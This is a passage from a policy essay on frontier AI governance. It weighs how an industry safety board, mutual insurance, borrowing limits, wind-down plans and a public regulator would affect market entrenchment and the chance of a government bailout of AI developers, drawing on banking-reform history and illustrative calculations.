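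The government could protect the models without rescuing the company's lenders. If guarding the weights took 300 specialists at $1 million each, it would cost $300 million a year, less than 1 percent of the cash OpenAI expects to lose this year. The government did something similar when USEC, which had enriched uranium for American reactors, went bankrupt in 2014. The Energy Department kept paying for work on its centrifuges, while bondholders and shareholders took heavy losses.

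Good standards from the board for protecting model weights would make an emergency less likely. But if the board's auditors had certified that a model was exceptionally dangerous, its developer could cite their report to argue that the company must not close. CAISI's tests could provide the same evidence without the board. Either way, the model's danger would be a much better reason to put it in public custody than to pay the company's debts.

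### Could the board make a rescue less likely?

If a slower race let the companies spend less, they would need less money from investors and lenders. For example, cutting OpenAI's expected 2027 spending of about $145 billion by 10 percent would reduce its cash loss from $40 billion to $25.5 billion. Safety standards might also prevent an accident that would drive away customers or lead to ruinous lawsuits.

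The saving is far from certain. Customers might pay less for models that improve slowly, and a 14 percent revenue shortfall would cancel the saving. OpenAI and Anthropic would still owe much of the money for the computing power they have already ordered. A slowdown agreed before they signed those contracts would have protected them better than one agreed now. The saving also depends on a pace agreement, which antitrust law probably forbids.

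### An illustrative calculation

The chance of a rescue is the chance that a developer gets into serious financial distress multiplied by the chance that the government rescues it if it does:

P(rescue) = P(distress) × P(rescue, given distress).

Suppose that without the board a developer has a 30 percent chance of distress over the next five years. Suppose also that one in three such cases would threaten the wider financial system. The government rescues the company half the time when there is such a threat and 5 percent of the time when there isn't. The chance of a rescue, given distress, is then

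(1/3 × 50%) + (2/3 × 5%) = 20%,

and the overall chance is 6 percent. All these figures are invented to show how the parts fit together.

Having fewer competitors should matter mostly when a company's failure wouldn't threaten the financial system, because that is when officials ask whether anyone else can do the company's work. In the table, having fewer competitors is assumed to double the chance of a rescue in those cases, from 5 to 10 percent.

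| Situation | Chance of distress | Rescue, given distress | Overall chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| No board | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| A board that only tests and audits | 30% | 20% | 6.0% |
| The board leaves fewer competitors | 30% | 23.3% | 7.0% |
| Fewer competitors, and cheap credit leads to more borrowing | 36% | 23.3% | 8.4% |
| The board slows the race and borrowing falls | 20% | 20% | 4.0% |
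| Fewer competitors, but less borrowing | 20% | 23.3% | 4.7% |
| No board, but two in three failures would threaten the financial system | 30% | 35% | 10.5% |

The last row has the highest chance of a rescue, and the board plays no part in it. The board could have the same effect by removing competitors only if that raised the chance of a rescue in the safer cases from 5 percent to 27.5 percent. The result therefore depends most on how far a developer's failure would spread, and that depends on who has lent money to the developer and its suppliers. Lockheed, AIG and the carmakers all got government help without a joint safety board.

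The board could make a rescue more or less likely. If it left fewer competitors but cut the chance of distress below about 26 percent, a rescue would be less likely than without the board.

A less likely rescue could still cost more. If the surviving developers took over their former competitors' customers, each would be larger and might need more money in a rescue. A 6 percent chance of a $50 billion rescue has an expected cost of $3 billion. With fewer competitors and less borrowing, the chance falls to 4.7 percent. But if the rescue then costs $75 billion, the expected cost rises to $3.5 billion.

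## Which rules would lower both risks?

Requiring every frontier developer to prepare for its own failure is the rule most likely to reduce both entrenchment and the chance of a bailout. If one failed, customers would keep their service, the models would be protected from theft, and officials would have less reason to rescue the owners. Giving outsiders real power over the board would also limit entrenchment without making a bailout much more likely. Other proposals, including public ownership and limits on borrowing, would reduce one risk but could increase the other.

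### Giving outsiders a say

Open membership would let any developer join the board on the founders' terms. This rule has few drawbacks, but it isn't enough, because the steel producers in *Allied Tube* won their vote by paying for 230 new members to join. A cap on each interest group's votes is safer. The American National Standards Institute, which accredits standards bodies, has traditionally allowed no single interest group more than a third of the seats on a committee that writes safety standards. On a 15-seat board, AI developers would get at most five. Even if the three founders held three of those, they would need five more votes for a majority. The board would lose some expertise, since many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the developers.

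Dividing the work among separate bodies would also help. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) points out that no single institution runs the internet. For example, one organisation develops its technical standards, and regional registries coordinate its address numbers. In AI, one body could write the tests and another could judge models against them, so that no company could influence both.

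Smaller developers also need to know when the rules will apply to them. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), a federal order of June 2026 lets officials classify the benchmarking process that determines which models count as "covered frontier models". Only a handful of companies attended the briefing on the framework. Smaller and open-source developers worry that the framework could entrench government-approved closed models.

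The board could avoid this by publishing its capability threshold and scoring method. It should probably keep the test questions secret, since developers could train their models on them and some questions might help people build weapons.

A capability threshold can still burden a challenger much more than the leaders, but fees based on revenue would reduce the difference. Suppose eight developers with combined revenue of $120 billion share a $200 million budget. A company with $600 million in revenue would pay $25 million, or 4.2 percent of its revenue, if the budget were split equally, but $1 million if it were split in proportion to revenue.

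A rejected developer needs a quick appeal to people who don't compete with it. A firm that FINRA refuses to admit can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court. An AI board without a public supervisor could use independent arbitrators. The developer couldn't release its model during the appeal, so the process needs a deadline. A start-up that spends $20 million a month would spend $120 million during a six-month appeal, compared with $20 million during a one-month appeal.

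### Watching the companies' meetings

Government observers and full records could provide much of the structure that Hanley and Rao want for AI safety talks. The Defense Production Act already requires similar precautions for voluntary agreements between companies. Federal officials attend the meetings and keep a word-for-word transcript, and each agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

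Observers at board meetings would make it harder for the companies to turn a discussion of testing into a deal on release dates. But companies might speak less frankly about security flaws, and a president could use the observers to pressure a developer. Publishing the minutes after a delay, without the technical details of any flaw, would reduce both problems.

An antitrust exemption like the one in the Banks–Schiff bill would be less dangerous if it covered only specified safety work and had an end date. Lawfare suggests a safe harbour for safety collaboration, or an exemption modelled on the one for sharing information about cyberattacks. Congress gave the law containing that cybersecurity exemption a ten-year limit, and the protection lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. An end date forces Congress to reconsider the exemption, but it can also accidentally interrupt useful cooperation.

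An end date can also make companies less likely to keep an agreement. If everyone knows the last day, the other companies can't punish one that cheats on that day. Each company then has a reason to cheat just before the others do, and the agreement may unravel from the end. That is good if the agreement is a cartel, but a temporary slowdown that protects the public would need outside auditors and legally enforceable penalties to keep companies from cheating.

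One member of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel argued that official guidance would be easier to amend or withdraw than an exemption passed by Congress. The panelist also feared that if companies were allowed to restrain competition for the sake of safety, they might soon be allowed to do so for other social goals.

### A public regulator

A public regulator would address entrenchment more directly, because companies would no longer write the rules for their competitors. In September, more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and common standards. Narechania and Sitaraman argue in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that rules set in advance are likely to work better in this concentrated industry than antitrust suits brought after the harm. One expert on the Chamber's panel also wanted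 regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had shown they lacked the incentive to protect the public.

Herbert Hovenkamp writes in The Monopoly Problem that legislation is too political and too slow for a technology that changes as fast as AI. Congress could partly solve this by setting the regulator's powers in law and letting the regulator update the safety tests. The agency should judge whether a model is safe, but it should not decide whether the market needs another developer, because the Civil Aeronautics Board used that kind of power to keep new airlines out.

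### Could the companies insure one another?

In a mutual insurer, the customers own the company and share any surplus. Benjamin Franklin founded America's first fire mutual in Philadelphia in 1752. Trout, Dattani and Kvist write in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that it encouraged building in brick and spread methods of fire prevention. The same three writers proposed a frontier AI mutual in September.

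Each developer would pay premiums into a common fund to compensate victims of covered accidents. If four equal members had to refill the fund after a $2 billion claim, each would pay $500 million, even if only one had been careless. This would give them a strong reason to inspect one another and demand better safeguards. An insurer that covers the whole industry also gains more from safety research that helps everyone, which LawAI illustrates with the example of an insurer that covers a whole neighbourhood.

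*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) contains the most detailed version. The law would require a few frontier developers to carry about $2 billion or more of cover for specific catastrophes, such as a failure of critical infrastructure. They could not use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. If they failed to form a mutual, the government could make ordinary insurers provide the cover jointly. Trout expects the members to lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do, and thinks a legal mandate could protect their safety cooperation from antitrust suits.

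The money has to be at risk before an accident. American nuclear operators have had to share the costs of one another's accidents since 1975, but they would pay only after an accident happened. Trout notes that they formed no effective self-regulatory body until after the accident at Three Mile Island.

It is unclear how well an insurer could judge the risk. Trout finds that cyber insurers have priced their total losses fairly well. In 2017, the year of the large NotPetya attack, they paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums. But they are much worse at telling a careful customer from a careless one. Insurers have also done badly with dangers they had not considered, and AI may produce several.

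The mutual would probably favour the incumbents unless the law prevented it. Trout reports that insurers might charge 6 to 10 percent of the amount covered for policies of up to a few hundred million dollars. At those rates, $2 billion of cover would cost $120 million to $200 million a year, although a mutual should charge less. The premium would be at most 0.3 percent of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, but 20 to 33 percent for a challenger with $600 million in revenue.

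Trout suggests that smaller developers could carry less insurance. This would make it affordable for them, but a small company's model could cause as much damage as a large one's, and someone else would have to pay for any damage above the insured amount.

Trout argues that banning captives protects competition, because otherwise the largest companies would insure themselves and leave the others without cover. That seems right, but under the ban the mutual would almost certainly be a monopoly owned by the leading developers. If the law required developers to have the mutual's cover, its owners could keep a competitor out by refusing to insure it. The law would need to guarantee cover to any developer that met published standards, with a public formula for premiums and a right of appeal to a state insurance regulator. Joint cover from ordinary insurers might be better for competition, though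 Trout ranks it second for safety and expects it to cost more.

The proposal's supporters have a commercial interest in AI insurance. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which combines insurance with safety standards and audits, but says the company did not fund the research. VentureBeat's *Former Anthropic exec raises $15M to insure AI agents* reports that an early Anthropic employee founded the company and that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann invested in it.

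AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* also supports the basic idea. It argues for compulsory liability insurance over private auditors, because insurers lose money when a safety rating is wrong. Car insurers, for example, fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

### Helping people instead of companies

Liability insurance pays for accidents but wouldn't help a developer that runs out of customers. For a market crash, the Open Markets Institute wants the government to let failing AI companies go bankrupt and to spend public money on workers, retirees, insurance policyholders and electricity customers. Electricity customers are included because utilities have borrowed heavily to build for AI demand, and a bankrupt data centre can't pay its share of the cost.

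OpenAI expects to lose $45 billion in cash this year. The same amount would pay about 3.5 million unemployed people $500 a week for six months. Such help reaches people whichever company fails, and it doesn't encourage developers to take risks. But it does less to stop a panic among lenders than a bailout would, and Congress would have to agree on it quickly.

Vanderbilt Law School's *Congress should start planning for a potential AI crash* describes a plan by Asad Ramzanali, who works on AI policy there. The plan starts with curbs on financial engineering. The Open Markets Institute similarly wants to stop companies from inflating one another's earnings through circular deals and from hiding debt in separate companies. It would also apply the disclosure rules for listed companies to large private ones, including OpenAI.

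Limits on borrowing would address the cause more directly, but they could entrench Google. If developers could borrow no more than twice their yearly profit, Google's parent company could borrow about $264 billion based on its 2025 profit, while OpenAI, which makes a loss, could borrow nothing. An unprofitable challenger would have to raise all its money by selling shares.

Limits on lenders would do less harm to competition. The Federal Reserve already limits what the largest banks may risk on one borrower, generally to 25 percent of their core capital. But a bank could stay within that limit and still risk all its core capital on one industry by lending the maximum to each of four AI companies. Private credit funds face no comparable limit. A cap on each lender's total exposure to AI would protect the financial system better, although it would make data centres more expensive to finance.

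### Why a promise never to rescue is hard to keep

A government may sincerely promise not to rescue companies and still rescue one when it fails. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott described this as the time-inconsistency problem in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a government that refuses to build flood defences for a plain where nobody should live. If people expect the government to build the defences once there are enough houses, they build houses there anyway, and the government then builds the defences.

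In an invented example for AI, a developer's collapse would cost the economy $80 billion and a rescue would cost $50 billion. If lenders believe that the government will refuse, they lend cautiously and the chance of failure is 5 percent. The expected cost is

0.05 × $80 billion = $4 billion.

If they expect a rescue, the developer borrows more and the chance of failure rises to 15 percent. The expected cost is then

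0.15 × $50 billion = $7.5 billion.

Refusing a rescue is therefore the better policy in advance. But once the developer has failed, a rescue saves $30 billion, and lenders can foresee this. Trout reaches the same conclusion about companies that are critical to the economy, and adds that help can also include emergency services or favourable contracts.

Reducing the damage from a collapse would change this calculation. If preparation cut that damage from $80 billion to $30 billion, refusing a bailout would be cheaper than granting one, even on the day of the failure, so lenders would have good reason to believe the government's promise to refuse. A stricter promise wouldn't change the calculation, and Congress can repeal a ban on bailouts in a crisis.

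### A plan for failure

A wind-down plan, which a company writes while it is healthy, sets out how it could fail without stopping essential services. For an AI developer, it would need at least four parts:

- **Money to keep running.** If serving customers costs $30 billion a year, 90 days cost about $7.5 billion. Continuing revenue would cover part of that, and the developer would hold a reserve for the rest.
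- **Computing power.** Cloud suppliers would agree in advance to keep the service running for those 90 days if someone paid them.
- **Custody of the models.** A named team would guard the weights, with its pay set aside. At the earlier estimate of $300 million a year, 90 days would cost about $75 million.
- **A way out for customers.** Hospitals and government agencies would have tested a replacement from another developer before they needed it.

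Most of these costs rise with a company's size, so the plan would burden challengers less than a fixed testing bill would. The reserve would still tie up cash that a developer could spend on research. The board could include such plans in its standards, but a government agency should approve and rehearse them, because competitors shouldn't see one another's contracts and weaknesses.

### What the banking reforms of 2010 achieved

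The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 is the best test of whether such preparation works. It limited the Federal Reserve's emergency lending and required the largest banks to write wind-down plans, known as living wills. It also let the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) take over a failing financial group, replace its managers and impose the losses on its owners and creditors. Under a later rule, the eight largest American banks must hold capital and long-term debt equal to at least 18 percent of their risk-weighted assets, so that investors' money can absorb a large loss.

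The plans were poor at first. In 2016 regulators rejected five of the eight banks' plans, including those of JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America, and required revisions. An AI developer's first plan would probably be no better, so regulators would need the power to reject it.

Bank creditors now seem to expect less support, although studies differ on how much has changed. *The End of Market Discipline?* (Acharya, Anginer and Warburton, 2016) examined bonds traded from 1990 to 2012. Riskier companies normally pay more to borrow, but among the largest financial institutions, riskier ones did not. Dodd–Frank had not ended investors' expectation of a rescue, but the study's data end before most of the reforms took effect.

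*The Decline of Too Big to Fail* (Berndt, Duffie and Zhu, 2025) covers a longer period and compares what the largest banks paid to borrow before and after Lehman Brothers failed, adjusting for how close each bank was to insolvency. Their borrowing became much more expensive, which suggests that creditors now expect far larger losses if such a bank fails. The result depends on a model of insolvency risk, because nobody can observe creditors' expectations directly.

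GAO's *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014) suggests that large banks could regain their borrowing advantage in a crisis. In all 42 of its statistical models, larger banks borrowed more cheaply than smaller ones in 2008 and 2009. For 2011 to 2013, more than half of the models showed the opposite. But many of them predicted that the large banks' advantage would return if risk rose to its 2008 level.

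The bank failures of 2023 tested the promise itself. Customers withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank on 9 March and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day. About 94 percent of its deposits were above the insurance limit. The bank had filed its first wind-down plan with the FDIC three months earlier. Regulators protected every depositor there and at Signature Bank by using an exception in an older law, not the takeover power that Congress had created in 2010. Protecting them cost an estimated $16 billion, which the FDIC charged to other banks.

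The government therefore let shareholders and bondholders take losses, as it had said it would, but it rescued large depositors, whose losses could have spread to other banks within hours. An AI developer has no depositors, so refusing to rescue it should be easier, provided that its lenders can bear the loss.

A plan can also go unused. When Credit Suisse neared collapse the same month, the Swiss authorities had a wind-down plan for it but instead arranged a sale to its rival UBS. Shareholders received about 3 billion francs, while investors in 16 billion francs of special bonds lost their entire investment.

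### If the government pays anyway

Since a promise not to bail out a developer could be broken, Congress could fix the terms of any rescue in advance. Suppose a failed developer has assets worth $60 billion and debts of $100 billion, and needs $20 billion of new money. Its old shareholders would get nothing. The lenders would reduce their claims to $40 billion and receive half of the new shares. The government would put in the $20 billion and receive the other half.

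The company would then have $80 billion of assets and $40 billion of debt, so its shares would be worth $40 billion in total. The government would hold $20 billion of shares in return for the $20 billion it put in, and the lenders would recover 60 cents on the dollar. If the government paid off the lenders in full instead, it would lose $40 billion.

Lenders who knew these terms would charge risky developers more from the start. The main drawback is that lenders might refuse to renew loans as soon as a developer looked weak, which could cause the failure they feared.

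### Where the two aims conflict

The table shows how each rule would probably affect the two risks.

| Rule | Entrenchment | Bailout |
|---|---|---|
| Votes for outsiders, published thresholds and appeals | Lower | Little change |
| Public regulator | Lower, if it doesn't limit the number of developers | Possibly likelier, if it shares the blame for a failure |
| Compulsory mutual insurance | Higher, unless newcomers are sure of cover | Less likely after an accident, unless the state backs the insurer |
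| Cap on developers' borrowing | Higher | Less likely |
| Cap on lenders' exposure to AI | Little change | Less likely |
| Wind-down plan | Lower, if it avoids a sale to a rival | Less likely |
| Ban on sales to the technology giants | Lower | Likelier, if there is no other buyer |
| Public ownership after a failure | Depends on how the state uses its power | Likelier a second time |

Mandatory insurance could still lead to a government bailout. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that catastrophic AI risks may need both a developers' mutual and government backstops. If a $50 billion accident exhausted a $2 billion fund, and no developer could legally operate without cover, the government would be under heavy pressure to rescue the insurer. A backstop with a fixed limit and an annual fee would at least make the cost visible in advance.

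The Open Markets Institute favours a ban on sales, which works much better with a wind-down plan. Without one, officials might have only days to choose between a bailout and a sale to Google or Microsoft. A 90-day reserve would give them time to find a smaller buyer or let the creditors take over.

Public ownership creates the hardest conflict to resolve. It lets taxpayers share in a recovery, but it gives the government a reason to protect the company from competitors and to rescue it again. A law could require the state to sell its shares within five years, bar the agency that regulates AI from holding them, and prohibit special treatment for the company in government contracts. These terms would still face the time-inconsistency problem, because a later government could extend the deadline, much as temporary control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac dragged on.
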